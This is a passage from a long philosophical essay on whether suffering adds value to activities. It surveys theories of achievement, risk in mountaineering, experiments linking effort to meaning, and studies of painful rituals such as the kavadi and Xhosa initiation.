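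More recent research on climbers mostly supports mastery. In the University of Mississippi's *Why Some Adventurers Chase Danger to Find Meaning* (2025), Christopher Newman says that awareness of death makes a climb more meaningful, but that climbers find the deepest fulfilment in preparation, teamwork and managing risk skilfully. Walton College's *Why do consumers risk their lives to climb mountains* lists similar findings and adds that the summit is not the main source of satisfaction, which weakens the case for goal completion. Training for months and taking pride in handling danger well can involve a great deal of suffering, but they don't require it.

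### Bradford's theory of achievement

These motives help explain why people climb, but people can be strongly motivated to do worthless things. In *Achievement*, an essay on her 2015 book of the same name, the philosopher Gwen Bradford explains why a hard climb might have value.

Bradford describes an achievement as a process, such as climbing, that ends in a product, such as being on the summit. The product need not be worth anything. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay achieved something great on Everest, but being on top of a mountain has no value in itself, and a helicopter passenger could get there without achieving anything. Bradford concludes that the process has to be difficult. In her example, tying shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, who has only one arm, but not for her.

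Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The process must be competent as well as difficult because a person can work very hard at a hopelessly confused plan. Competence requires that the person understand what she is doing well enough to deserve credit for the result. Luck can still play a part, as it did in the development of penicillin.

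Bradford explains the value of achievement through perfectionism, a theory with roots in Aristotle which holds that exercising characteristically human capacities is good. Reason is the usual example of such a capacity, and Bradford adds the will. People exercise the will extensively when they do something difficult, so every achievement involves it, and competence involves reason as well. Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, a detailed critique of Bradford's theory, explains that Bradford also considers an achievement an organic unity. In her view, its parts are will and reason, not pain, and they are worth more working together in a single process than they would be separately.

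One objection to the theory is that it counts chores as achievements. Washing all one's clothes by hand would be very difficult, but it hardly seems worth doing. Bradford accepts that it would be an achievement but says that people usually have better ones to pursue. She points out that many people bake bread or brew beer at home when they could easily buy better. They do this in their free time, for no further reason, which suggests that they value the difficulty for its own sake. Her examples help the abolitionist because few home bakers suffer much, which suggests that people can value difficulty without much suffering.

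Another of Bradford's examples looks more favourable to suffering. As Hirji retells it, Smith and Jones write equally good novels. Smith has the usual frustrations, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health and finds the writing agonising. Bradford thinks that Jones has achieved more because his task was more difficult. But Jones also suffers more than Smith, so a defender of suffering could credit the agony instead, and the example alone can't rule that out. Bradford's theory gives a reason to credit the difficulty, because overcoming difficulty exercises the will and merely being in agony doesn't.

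### A climb that is hard but painless

Suppose two equally strong women are climbing the same rock face with the same rope. One has aching lungs and burning hands, and badly wants to go home. The other has taken a perfect painkiller that also removes distress, but is otherwise in the same condition. Bradford measures difficulty by effort alone, so she would have to compare how much effort each woman makes. The answer depends on what effort includes, but she treats effort as too familiar to need a definition.

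If effort means exerting muscles and attention, the two climbs are equally valuable. If it also includes resisting the urge to stop, the woman in pain exerts more effort, and her climb is worth more. Even then, pain counts only because it gives the will something to work against. The other woman could make up the difference by choosing a longer route. She might also have to resist the pull of something more pleasant, as Maya would if she left a warm room at +90 for a ridge at +75, and as people already do when they refuse dessert. An abolitionist can therefore accept all of Bradford's theory and still want to get rid of the pain.

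Hirji objects that Bradford considers only one capacity. She imagines a violinist who practises a very complex piece for months and then plays it with ease. By Bradford's measure, that ease reduces his achievement, and an amateur who struggles through the same piece achieves more. Bradford replies that the performance is impressive by the standards of talented violinists but is no achievement for him. Bradford could also say that his years of practice were the achievement. Hirji answers that if he injured his wrist just before the concert, he would have achieved less, even though he had done all the practice. That seems right, and many climbers would say the same about moving fluently over hard rock.

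Hirji's other main example comes from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William gets an education and time to write, and produces masterpieces, while Judith faces housework, discouragement and a forced marriage, and manages only some middling sonnets. If Judith has to try harder, Bradford must say that her achievement has more essential value than William's masterpieces, and more than the better poems she would have written in an easier life. Bradford can reply that it took extraordinary determination for Judith to write anything. Hirji agrees but thinks Judith has still lost something, because most of her effort went into overcoming obstacles outside the writing.

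Hirji proposes that an achievement tests the limit of some valuable capacity, such as reason, creativity, physical ability or the will. The same activity can therefore be a greater achievement of one capacity than of another. A gifted songwriter with a concussion who writes mediocre songs through headaches and memory lapses achieves a lot by force of will but less than usual as a songwriter.

By this standard, the woman on the painkiller achieves as much as a climber, provided the route takes her to the limit of her strength and skill, though she may achieve less by force of will. Hirji counts most of Everest's difficulty as internal to climbing, since it demands endurance, patience and concentration. Altitude sickness is harder to classify, because it can bring headaches and confusion much like the songwriter's and may prevent people from climbing as well as they can. Many mountaineers admire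 an ascent of Everest without bottled oxygen more than one with it, but oxygen makes the climb physically easier as well as less miserable, so their admiration doesn't show that the misery counts.

Hirji's account doesn't combine the separate verdicts into one, so it can't settle whether Jasmin Paris would have lost anything overall by finishing the Barkley without pain. Hirji also discusses von Kriegstein, who would measure difficulty partly by how likely an average adult is to fail. If every Barkley runner took the painkiller, more would probably finish, and by this measure finishing would be worth less, though the organisers could offset this by adding a sixth loop.

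### Risk as part of the value

Danger is separate from difficulty and suffering, since a climber can die on an easy slope while enjoying the climb. Ebert and Robertson, two philosophers who also climb, argue that mountaineering can be worthwhile partly because it is risky. They use "risk" to mean a combination of how likely an accident is and how bad it would be.

Ebert and Robertson first ask how dangerous climbing is, because the public and climbers tend to disagree. The public hears mostly about disasters, which come easily to mind, while climbers also hear about ordinary successes. Accident totals can mislead too. Hillwalking killed more people in Switzerland in 2010 than the other mountain sports in their comparison put together, but many more people walk than climb, and some of them go every week. Deaths per hour are a better measure. Judging by figures for members of the German Alpine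 Club, alpine climbing appears to be deadlier per hour than hillwalking but less deadly than some everyday activities. Ebert and Robertson warn that these members are probably better trained than most climbers and mostly stay off the highest mountains.

Denali, the 6,200-metre peak in Alaska, is much more dangerous. Ebert and Robertson cite research from 2008 that implies about 6.3 deaths per million hours on the mountain, and note that the rate was slowly falling. The rate is about 1.5 for competitive marathons and between 3.4 and 8.5 for motorcycling, so an hour on Denali was roughly as deadly as an hour on a motorcycle. But climbers stay on the mountain day and night, much longer than the hour or two of a motorcycle ride. At 6.3 deaths per million hours, someone who spent three weeks there would have had about a 1 in 300 chance of dying.

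Most defenders of climbing say that it is worth doing despite such risks. The philosopher Kevin Krein, for example, thinks that climbers value nature, challenge and exhilaration, and that risk is only a means to some of these. He points out that people could get exhilaration more easily from fast driving. Ebert and Robertson reply that a climber's exhilaration is a particular kind that comes from facing and overcoming danger on a mountain, so the risk is part of the good itself. They add that the climber must have good evidence that the risk is acceptable and within her ability, and must then deal with it skilfully, so someone who survives a reckless climb by luck gets no credit.

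Ebert and Robertson may be right that a riskless climb would feel different, but it can still be just as good. Indoor and sport climbers often take long falls with little chance of injury, and many of them seem happy with that. They mention Louis Lachenal, who could no longer climb seriously after frostbite on the first ascent of Annapurna. He took to driving dangerously but did not find it a satisfactory substitute. Since driving still gave him risk, his disappointment suggests that risk was not the main thing he missed about climbing.

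Even if risk has this value, that is little reason to think suffering does. The skier Stefano de Benedetti, describing slopes where a fall would have killed him, recalled concentrating so hard that he had no room for other thoughts. He called it probably the highest moment of his life. Ebert and Robertson value the competent handling of a real threat, which a person can do calmly. A rule against intense suffering could leave that intact, though risk may mean something different to a digital person with a backup.

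### Costs to other people

Loewenstein's own climbing shows how hard the two conditions are to meet. In APS Observer's *Mountainous Memoirs*, he recalls nearly killing his wife, Donna, on Mount Assiniboine in the Canadian Rockies, probably in 1986. Bad weather had kept them from climbing for days. At four in the morning, the other climbers in their hut looked at the sky and went down, but he insisted on going up. On the descent, the couple got lost in a snowstorm and ended up on the nearly vertical north face, under an almost continuous avalanche. They lowered themselves on ropes anchored to blocks of ice. He didn't trust the ice, but he angrily assured her that it would hold. She lost a crampon on the way down, and they reached shelter at one in the morning.

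The climb was reckless by Ebert and Robertson's standard, because he had gone up out of frustration and against the evidence. Yet he reports that Donna called it a great experience, and he thinks such adventures strengthened their marriage. People can evidently value an ordeal they should never have begun. Their friends were angry with him for putting her at risk. He gave up climbing when he had children because he "couldn't tolerate the risk".

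A climber's consent doesn't cover the people who depend on her. Ebert and Robertson cite the mountaineer Steve House, who had shared a rope with 19 people who later died, and the ice climber Will Gadd, who had lost 27 friends in the mountains. Both men pursue extreme forms of the sport, so their losses aren't typical, but each death also left others grieving. Rescuers accept some danger when they take the job, but they don't choose the storm that a stranger's bad decision sends them into. These harms come mainly from accidents, so taking the pain out of climbing would not prevent them, and might cause more if climbers missed the early signs of frostbite.

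### Experiments on effort and meaning

The psychologist Michael Inzlicht has tested whether effort alone makes an activity feel worthwhile, using tasks with no obvious point. In Hidden Brain's *Doing it the Hard Way*, he describes one that requires effort but no pain. Some people see a four-digit number and add three to each digit, turning 2415 into 5748. Others add zero, so they only have to remember the number and repeat it. Those who add three rate the task as more important and meaningful than those who add zero, and in some cases feel that they are learning or mastering something.

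Inzlicht's team also asked people to rate 40 to 50 everyday activities, such as bathing, going to parties and doing taxes. People said they got less pleasure from activities that took more effort, but found them more meaningful. This doesn't show that effort creates the meaning, because people work hardest at things that already matter to them, such as caring for a sick child. The digit task avoids this problem, though people may be telling themselves that their effort was worth it, which psychologists call effort justification.

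In one study in Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht's *Experimental evidence that exerting effort increases meaning* (2025), people who wrote without ChatGPT found their prose more meaningful than people who wrote with its help. They also wanted as much money for it as the ChatGPT group wanted for its more polished text. But writing alone also makes a person the sole author, and an experiment in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* suggests that authorship matters separately from effort. Participants found a task slightly less meaningful (by about 0.07 standard deviations) when they thought AI rather than a person had written some earlier slogans. They were also 3.4 percentage points less willing to add a slogan of their own.

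The most useful evidence for a dispute about hobbies comes from Campbell, Depow and colleagues (2025), in *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life*, who ran five studies with 2,569 people in total:

| Participants | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,145 | Asked people to rate activities | Effortful activities were more meaningful but less enjoyable |
| 375 and 389 (two studies) | Compared Sudoku with watching videos | Sudoku felt more meaningful |
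| 400 | Compared Sudoku with an easy clicking game | Sudoku felt more meaningful |
| 260 | Asked people about their activities as they happened in daily life | Effortful leisure was meaningful and stayed enjoyable |

The last study supports the abolitionist's case most. Other activities tended to become less enjoyable as they took more effort, but leisure did not. People in the first study had rated effortful activities as less enjoyable, so they may underrate such activities when they aren't doing them. If people can find meaning in effort while enjoying themselves, the meaning doesn't come from feeling bad. However, the last study couldn't control what people chose to do, and people presumably drop hobbies they dislike.

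Other researchers disagree about whether people ever enjoy effort itself. A review of 170 studies, with 4,670 participants in 29 countries, found that people generally dislike mental work, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. One of the reviewers, Erik Bijleveld, suggests in Popular Science's *Study confirms that thinking hard is unpleasant* that chess players may play despite the effort, because the game rewards them in other ways. But people may be able to learn to like effort. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) rewarded people for working hard on a mental task, then gave them another task without rewards. Among 194 participants, those rewarded for effort showed more activity in a smiling muscle after working on the second task. So even if effort usually feels unpleasant now, that may depend on training and biology that others could change.

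### How much effort is enough

In their Sudoku studies, Campbell and colleagues found that the gain in meaning levelled off as effort increased. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, instead describe an inverted U, in which meaning rises with moderate effort and falls when effort becomes overwhelming. Either pattern would fit Bloom's guess that meaning has a threshold. Neither would give anyone a reason to seek the most gruelling ordeal available, because extra effort would eventually stop adding meaning or start to reduce it. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, which draws on five studies with 3,323 people, including military veterans, describes a stable tendency to derive meaning from effort that is stronger in some people than in others. Mountaineers may well have more of this tendency than most, in which case meaning could start to fall at a much higher level of effort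 for them.

Zohar and her co-authors worry that AI will remove too much friction, by which they mean difficulty in pursuing a goal, often with frustration and corrective feedback. They compare a hiker who struggles to a summit with people who ride up on a chairlift. All of them reach the top, but only the hiker gets the learning, motivation and meaning that come from the struggle. They don't object to every convenience, and they accept washing machines because they think these remove only tedious friction.

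The chairlift removes the walking, the skill and the chance of failing along with the discomfort. An abolitionist wants to remove only the discomfort, so a fair comparison would include another hiker who walks every step, gets lost, corrects her mistakes and never feels miserable. Nothing in the illustration suggests she would get less out of her day than the hiker who suffers. Zohar and colleagues could reply that frustration makes people notice and correct their mistakes, but the dispute would then return to whether Pearce's gradients could do the same.

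Sudoku also involves far less hardship than climbing Everest. A puzzle takes minutes and causes mild frustration at worst, while an expedition takes weeks, and climbers can die or lose toes to frostbite. The puzzlers rated their task soon after doing it, whereas a climber may spend decades deciding what a mountain meant to her. The experiments therefore show that people can get some meaning from effort without much suffering, but they can't show that the same is true of the deepest meaning people report. Researchers could run a closer test by giving half of a large group of trekkers a drug that prevents altitude headaches and the other half a placebo, then asking everyone a year later how much the trek had meant to them.

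## Painful rituals and initiation ordeals

Nobody has yet run such a trial on trekkers, but researchers have measured people before and after painful religious rituals. The best-studied is the kavadi, which millions of Tamil Hindus around the world perform in honour of the god Murugan. Most of the measurements come from Mauritius, where the kavadi festival is a national holiday.

### The kavadi

According to UConn Today's *Study*, devotees pierce their skin in deference to Murugan, who defeated a demon with a spear in the story behind the festival. In the week before, they fast, sleep on the floor and abstain from sex. On the day, helpers push needles, hooks and skewers through the men's skin. Some men get one or two piercings, and others get several hundred. The largest are rods as thick as broomsticks that go through both cheeks, according to Sapiens' *How Rituals of Pain Help Heal*.

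Each man then lifts a portable altar, also called a kavadi, onto his shoulders. It can be more than three metres tall and weigh up to 60 kg. He carries it for several hours under a tropical sun, barefoot on hot asphalt or in shoes made of upright nails. Some men also drag chariots the size of minivans by hooks in their backs. At the end they climb 242 steps to the temple, where they can put down the altars and take out the piercings. Women do a much milder version, carrying a pot of milk or a miniature kavadi, with a single needle or just a scarf over the mouth.

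Many devotees perform the kavadi because they promised it to Murugan in return for a favour, such as healing for themselves or a relative. But when the anthropologist Dimitris Xygalatas asked people why they took part in piercing or fire-walking, they most often said that they had always done it, he told UConn Today in *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals*. Friends and relatives help to build the altar, and the household gives a large dinner afterwards. The household usually keeps the altar in the house or yard and hangs photographs of the piercings on the walls. People regard regular performers as more devout and trustworthy. These other benefits make it hard to work out what the pain contributes.

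### Health before and after the ritual

*Effects of extreme ritual practices on psychophysiological well-being* (Xygalatas, Khan and colleagues, 2019) compared 19 men who performed the kavadi in the town of Quatre Bornes with 20 matched men who did not. The comparison men were also Tamil Hindus who lived in the same town and attended the same temple. Two performers dropped out early, leaving 37 men.

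The men wore an armband for three weeks over two months, one about three weeks before the ritual, one during the festival and one about three weeks after it. The armband recorded their sleep, activity and skin conductance, which rises with stress. The researchers also measured the men's heart rate every day and asked them about depression, anxiety, quality of life and general health before and after the ritual.

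The performers' ratings of their own health rose by an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale, while the comparison men's fell slightly, a difference of 0.61 points. The change in quality of life was also 0.29 points better among the performers, but about half of that difference came from a decline among the comparison men. Depression and anxiety did not change, but both started so low (about 3 out of 27 and 4 out of 21) that they had little room to improve. Changes in heart rate, skin conductance and sleep did not differ between the groups. The researchers therefore found no lasting physical harm, though 17 performers are too few to reveal an uncommon infection or injury.

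The improvement in health is weak evidence that the ordeal helped. Its p-value was 0.04, so a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the ritual had no effect. But the researchers tested seven outcomes, and if those were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. A man who has just kept a vow in return for healing also has a strong reason to say he feels better, and his answer to one question about general health could reflect either hope or recovery.

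The men also chose whether to take part. A man may be more likely to make a vow when he is unusually ill, and many illnesses would have eased anyway. The researchers adjusted for age, body mass and physical activity, but they couldn't adjust for everything that leads a man to choose piercing. The comparison men did not perform the kavadi at all, so they missed the vow, the crowd and the congratulations as well as the needles. Even a perfectly reliable difference between the groups would therefore not show that pain caused it.

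In one comparison of more pain with less, men with 100 or more piercings later rated their health 0.72 points higher than men with only a few, after adjustment for their earlier ratings. In Sapiens, Xygalatas described these men as half of the group, but the paper reports only four. The heavily pierced men tended to be poorer and may more often have had a chronic illness, which would have given them more room to improve and more reason to expect a cure. Stress during the ritual, measured from the skin, did not clearly predict better health.

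Xygalatas and colleagues propose two explanations for the benefit, which could both be true. The pain and exertion of a long ordeal may release endorphins and endocannabinoids, which can relieve pain and produce euphoria, much like a runner's high. The devotee may also benefit from what the act means to him and his neighbours, because he expects to be healed, feels proud of himself, and receives more respect and support from other people.

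Neither explanation gives pain any value of its own. If the benefit is chemical, a drug or an altered gene might provide it more safely. Jo Cameron, for example, has unusually high blood levels of the endocannabinoid anandamide without going through any ordeal. If the benefit comes from meaning and respect, the pain helps only because people treat it as significant, and they might come to treat something else as significant instead.

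### Donations from performers and watchers

According to Aarhus University's *IMC Researchers Published in Psychological Science*, a 2013 study by Xygalatas and his colleagues examined generosity among 86 men in Mauritius, only 19 of whom performed the painful ritual. Others walked alongside the performers, and another group attended an evening of singing and collective prayer during the same festival. The researchers paid each man 200 rupees, about two days' wages for an unskilled worker, and let him anonymously give any part of it to the temple.

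The men who had only prayed gave the least. The performers gave more, and the men who had walked beside them gave the most, co-author Andreas Roepstorff told ScienceNordic in *Extreme rituals enhance social cohesion*. Xygalatas told UConn Today that the performers and watchers gave over twice as much as those who had prayed. Men who reported more pain also gave more, and Patheos' *Extreme rituals promote prosociality* (2014) adds that this was true even of the watchers, who had presumably felt pain only in sympathy. Dolan (2013), in *Painful and extreme rituals enhance social cohesion and charity*, reports that the researchers controlled for age, religiosity and temple attendance.

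Seeing someone close to him suffer seems to make a man more generous, even if he doesn't suffer himself. However, the watchers had all performed the kavadi in earlier years, so their generosity may have come from those ordeals, or from the devotion that led them to take part. The performers may also have felt that they had already given the temple enough that day. Because the money went to Murugan's temple, the donations measure loyalty to a religious community better than kindness in general. But the performers were more likely than the men who had prayed to describe themselves as Mauritian rather than Hindu, so their loyalty did not seem to make them more sectarian.

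### The cost to relatives

Watching a painful ritual can be tiring. In *The Fire-Walker's High*, Fischer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2014) studied a festival for the goddess Kali in the Mauritian village of Pointe aux Piments. Participants walk barefoot for hours without food or water. At the temple, the fire-walkers walk on sword edges and then cross glowing charcoal. Relatives join the procession and support them, sometimes physically, but stay off the coals. The researchers asked everyone to mark their happiness and fatigue on a 20 cm line before and after the ritual. The scores below are in centimetres and are adjusted for how people felt beforehand.

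| Group | People | Happiness afterwards | Fatigue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-walkers | 28 | 18.5 | 6.3 |
| Relatives in the procession | 22 | 16.8 | 9.0 |
| Unrelated spectators | 20 | 14.7 | 5.6 |

The relatives' fatigue almost doubled during the day, while that of the fire-walkers and spectators did not change significantly. Victoria University of Wellington's *Witnessing ritual pain exhausting for loved ones* concluded that watching may be more exhausting than suffering. That is possible, but the difference in final fatigue between relatives and fire-walkers could well be due to chance (p = 0.12). Fire-walkers ended the day happier than spectators, but no group's happiness rose significantly during the day.

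Fischer and colleagues think that the relatives probably suffered through empathy and, unlike the fire-walkers, had no rush of relief at the end. An earlier study of fire-walking in the Spanish village of San Pedro Manrique supports the part about empathy. The heart rates of fire-walkers and their friends and relatives rose and fell almost in unison, while those of visitors did not. If ordeals bind people together by making them feel one another's distress, then they also distress people who never volunteered. A fire-walker's family may suffer even when everything goes well, unlike a climber's family, which suffers mostly when there is an accident.

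### Severe initiations

Xygalatas told Dolan that people who endure a lot to enter a group value their membership more. The classic evidence is a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills. They recruited 63 college women for a discussion group about the psychology of sex, and told some of them they first had to pass a test. In the severe version, a woman read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. In the mild version, she read words related to sex but not obscene. A third of the women took no test.

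Each woman then listened to what she thought was a live discussion by the group she was joining. It was really a recording, on the sexual behaviour of animals, that Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. The women who had taken the severe test rated the discussion and its participants more highly than the others did. Those who had taken the mild test gave about the same ratings as those who had taken none.

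Aronson and Mills explained this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that conflict. A woman who has humiliated herself to join a group doesn't want to think the group is boring. She can't undo the humiliation, so she raises her opinion of the group. This is a form of effort justification, which also complicates the experiments on effort and meaning.

Other explanations were possible. The explicit passages might have aroused the women or made them expect livelier meetings later. Relief that the test was over might also have made anything afterwards seem pleasant. In 1966 Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson tried to rule these explanations out by using electric shocks instead. Some women believed the shocks were a test for joining a group, and others believed they were part of an unrelated experiment. All of them then heard a dull discussion. Stronger shocks made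 the group more attractive only to women who thought the shocks were part of getting in. Relief should have affected both sets of women equally, so the result favours effort justification.

More recent evidence is less favourable. In *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022), Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed 126 new members of an American fraternity through a real induction and found little support for the idea that harsher hazing made them feel closer to the group. Perhaps months of harassment work differently from a few minutes of embarrassment, because new members have time to blame the people who mistreat them. In 2024, a team led by David Vaidis repeated a different classic test of cognitive dissonance in 39 laboratories. The theory predicted that people who freely chose to write an essay against their own opinion would change their minds more than people who had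 little choice, but they did not. Neither result refutes Aronson and Mills, but together they make it risky to assume that effort justification works reliably.

### Shared pain and cooperation

Brock Bastian, who debated Pearce, thinks that pain can bring people together even when it isn't a test for joining a group. In experiments he published with Jolanda Jetten and Laura Ferris in 2014, small groups of strangers did painful tasks, such as picking objects out of ice water and holding a squat. Other groups did similar tasks without the pain, using water at room temperature. People who had been in pain together felt closer and cooperated more in an economic game. In another experiment, eating hot chillies together led to more cooperation than eating sweets together.

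In a common version of the game, each player chooses a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Everyone earns the most if the whole group chooses 7. But the lowest number in the group limits what the others earn, and a player who chooses high when somebody else chooses low earns the least. Choosing a high number therefore shows trust that the others will choose high too.

*Effects of Positive and Negative Experiences on Cooperative Behavior* describes similar results with pepper and candy. People who tasted pepper cooperated more than people who tasted candy, but only if the others in the group were tasting the same thing. This suggests that unpleasantness alone did not produce the cooperation.

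Pleasant experiences can also increase cooperation. In one experiment in *Shared experiences and prosocial responding*, 129 people listened to enjoyable music either with others or alone. Those who listened together chose 5.17 on average in the first round of the game, compared with 4.42 for those who listened alone. Exertion may also contribute. In *Social Bonds and Exercise*, Davis, Taylor and Cohen (2015) found that rowers cooperated more after moderate exercise than after light exercise. Rowing in time with one another made no difference.

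These experiments suggest that sharing something intense matters more than suffering. Candy is a weak comparison for pepper because it is much easier to ignore. A better test would compare pepper with an equally absorbing pleasure, such as a roller coaster ride for people who love them. Eating pepper is also much less painful than having a skewer pushed through the cheeks. If a mouthful of pepper is enough to make strangers cooperate, groups would still have plenty of ways to bond under a rule against intense suffering.

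### Whether to believe people who praise their ordeals

Many people who have been through an ordeal say it was worth it. If people come to value things because they suffered for them, they would say this whether or not it was true. The women in the severe test praised a discussion that Aronson and Mills had deliberately made worthless. An abolitionist can argue that devotees and initiates are making the same mistake on a larger scale. Pearce said much the same of the imaginary artist who was grateful for losing both legs.

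Effort justification could make participants' praise weak evidence that an ordeal was valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people praise an ordeal that did them good, and that effort justification leads 80% to praise one that did them none. Someone who initially gave an ordeal a 50% chance of being valuable should raise her estimate only to about 53% after hearing a participant praise it (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.8). If only 20% of people praised useless ordeals, the same praise would raise it to about 82%. The argument therefore depends on how strong effort justification is outside the laboratory, and the fraternity study suggests that it may be weak.

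Defenders of ordeals can reply that a community can get better when its members value it, whereas a dull recorded discussion stays dull however much a listener admires it. This is a better reply than disputing the size of the effect. If a man's ordeal leads him to care more about his neighbours, he may visit them when they are ill and lend them money, and they may do the same for him. His belief that the group is worth belonging to then becomes true, even if he first came to it by justifying his pain. Parents may also persuade themselves that their sleepless nights were worthwhile, but few people would conclude that their love for their children is a mistake.

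This reply defends the bond, not the pain that led to it. It would also apply to some terrible groups, since a gang that beats its recruits may end up with loyal members who look after one another. To tell a good ordeal from a bad one, we would need evidence besides the approval of people who went through it, such as the views of those who regretted it or a comparison with similar groups that ask for less. The women in Aronson and Mills's experiment also gave a better opinion only of the group, and did not say that reading obscenities to a stranger had been good for them.

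Devotees don't seem to think that more pain is better either. In *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, researchers showed 369 Tamils and Christians a picture of someone performing the kavadi or hiking with a heavy backpack, and asked them to imagine doing the same. For the kavadi, Tamils listed more benefits than Christians did, especially closeness to God and purification. When asked whether taking part more intensely would make the benefits more likely, both groups most often answered "not at all". Tamils also expected less pain, with an estimated 77% chance of saying that the kavadi would hurt little or not at all, compared with 41% for Christians. They may have been following a custom that forbids devotees to show pain, which others take as a sign of insincerity. But if even the participants play down the pain, their testimony gives little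 support to the view that suffering is the valuable part.

### How far people choose these ordeals

Tamils in Mauritius don't have to perform the kavadi every year, and many do so only when they have something to ask for. The ritual is therefore a fairly good example of a chosen ordeal, though some children as young as seven or eight carry small altars or have a piercing. Poverty also affects the choice. *Socioeconomic variation in motivations for ritual practice* (2025), from LEVYNA, a Czech laboratory that studies religion, reports that poorer people turn to ritual more for material security and safety, while richer people have more spiritual, social or cultural aims. A sick man who can't afford a doctor may sincerely vow to perform the kavadi even though he would have preferred to see a doctor.

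Initiation is often less voluntary. Xygalatas notes in Sapiens that in many societies a person who refuses a rite of passage faces humiliation, exclusion or worse. In *Long Walk to Freedom*, Nelson Mandela described being circumcised at 16 in the traditional Xhosa initiation into manhood in South Africa. The pain felt like fire in his veins, and he was ashamed that it had briefly overcome him. He also explained that, by Xhosa custom, a boy who avoided the ritual would not count as a man and could not marry or inherit from his father.

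Some boys still look forward to initiation, and pressure doesn't make every decision involuntary. People who study for exams partly because their parents would be ashamed if they failed are still choosing to study. But choosing a hardship also requires a rough idea of what it involves, and initiates traditionally keep what happens at initiation schools secret. A boy may know that initiation will hurt without knowing how badly his school treats initiates or how likely he is to die there.

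Initiation can be fatal. South Africa holds initiation seasons in winter and summer, and provincial committees report deaths to the national government. They had counted 43 deaths in the 2026 winter season by the middle of July, including 18 in Mpumalanga and 14 in the Eastern Cape (allAfrica, *South Africa*, 2026). By August the number had risen to 49 (Mazibuko, *Another deadly winter initiation season*, 2026). The preliminary count for the summer season was 20 on 7 December, including 14 in the Eastern Cape, according to allAfrica. Most of the causes are still unknown, and not every death resulted from the ritual itself. One was a suspected suicide, and another initiate was hit by a truck.

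Mazibuko's article attributed the winter deaths to illegal schools, but 17 of the 20 summer deaths happened at legal ones. Registration is therefore not enough to keep boys alive. The figures don't prove that legal schools are more dangerous, because far more boys may attend them, and nobody can calculate the risk to each initiate without attendance figures. In November, officials told Parliament about gaps in how schools are approved, practitioners are screened and boys' medical fitness is checked, and said their goal was zero casualties, according to SAnews' *Department steps up oversight to prevent initiation deaths* (2026).

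Some initiates did not choose to attend. Officials recorded 11 abduction cases in the Northern Cape during the summer season, and eNCA's *Winter initiation death toll rises to 35* (2026) reported 12 abducted initiates by mid-July. Authorities also removed 213 initiates from illegal schools in the summer season, though some may have gone willingly. In the Free State, one initiate reportedly escaped, but people from the school tracked him down and brought him back. Even if he had agreed to go at first, he had clearly changed his mind. He later developed complications and died.

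Social pressure gives abolitionists an argument that doesn't depend on whether pain has value. Where a boy can become a man only through a painful ritual, each boy may have good reason to go through with it even if all of them would prefer a gentler custom, because none of them can change the custom by refusing alone. A ban could help them all, since people could hardly despise a boy for avoiding a ritual that was forbidden to everyone. The argument is strong where people who refuse face serious social consequences, but it does little to justify stopping a man who would perform the kavadi even if his neighbours didn't care.

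### Would a painless version work?

Costly signalling theory offers the clearest reason to think that a painless ritual would fail. Groups want to know who is committed to them, and anyone can claim to be. An ordeal is more convincing than a claim if committed people find it worthwhile and freeloaders don't. Suppose that acceptance by the group is worth 10 to everyone. A believer puts the net burden of the kavadi at 6 because he expects a blessing from Murugan, while a freeloader, who expects none, puts it at 14. The believer would gain 4 by taking part and the freeloader would lose 4, so only believers take part and the group can trust that they are committed.

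If an anaesthetic reduces the burden of the ritual to 1 for both the believer and the freeloader, the freeloader gains 9 and joins in, so the group can no longer use the ritual to identify who is committed. But this shows only that a signal has to be burdensome. Several weekends of work on the temple roof would separate the two just as well if the believer put the burden of that work at 6 and the freeloader put it at 14.

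LEVYNA reports that among the Tamils of Mauritius, low-status men mostly signal with their bodies, for example through the number of piercings, while high-status men carry larger and more expensive altars. Most people spend between 3,000 and 5,000 rupees on an altar, but some spend as much as 40,000, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research sheds light on how social hierarchies influence extreme collective rituals*. A rule against pain would therefore be hardest on poor men, who can't afford an expensive altar. They could give time instead, unless they already work every day.

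A vow is harder to replace than a signal. A man who promised Murugan an ordeal hasn't kept his word if he arranges to feel nothing. Similarly, a painless penance wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks he deserves to suffer. Fischer and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastian in which people who had recalled doing something unethical were more willing to cause themselves pain, rated the pain as more intense and felt less guilty afterwards. Such a person might be wrong about what he deserves, and he could make amends by helping whoever he wronged, but that would have a different meaning. As for vows, the tradition already lets women honour Murugan with a pot of milk and a scarf, and there is no obvious reason why he could not accept the same from men.

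Men in South Africa can be circumcised in a hospital with an anaesthetic, but many Xhosa communities refuse to treat a man who does this as properly initiated. A hospital patient avoids the pain, but he also misses the traditional weeks of seclusion, the teaching by older men, the company of the other boys and the celebration when they come home, so the refusal doesn't show that the pain itself is essential. A fair test would keep all of these and add only the anaesthetic. If the community still rejected the boys, it would presumably be because, as Mandela's shame suggests, it wants a boy to show that he can hide his pain, which he can't do unless the cut hurts.

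## Fasting and the value of going without

Being pierced with a skewer or circumcised adds pain that would not otherwise occur, whereas a person who fasts only declines to eat. She may be just as hungry as a person who has run out of food, but she could have eaten. The economist Amartya Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, used this contrast to argue that what a person does is defined partly by the options she turns down.

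In standard economic theory, a set of options is as good as the best option in it. If a diner orders soup and the kitchen then runs out of everything else, she is no worse off by this measure, because she still gets the soup she wanted. Sen thinks people can lose something in such cases. He writes x/S for choosing x from a set of options S. If x is a day without food and S includes eating, x/S is a fast. If the food disappears, leaving a smaller set T in which going without is the only option, x/T is starvation, and the person is no longer giving anything up. Sen concludes that losing the chance to eat is a real loss even for someone who had no intention of eating.

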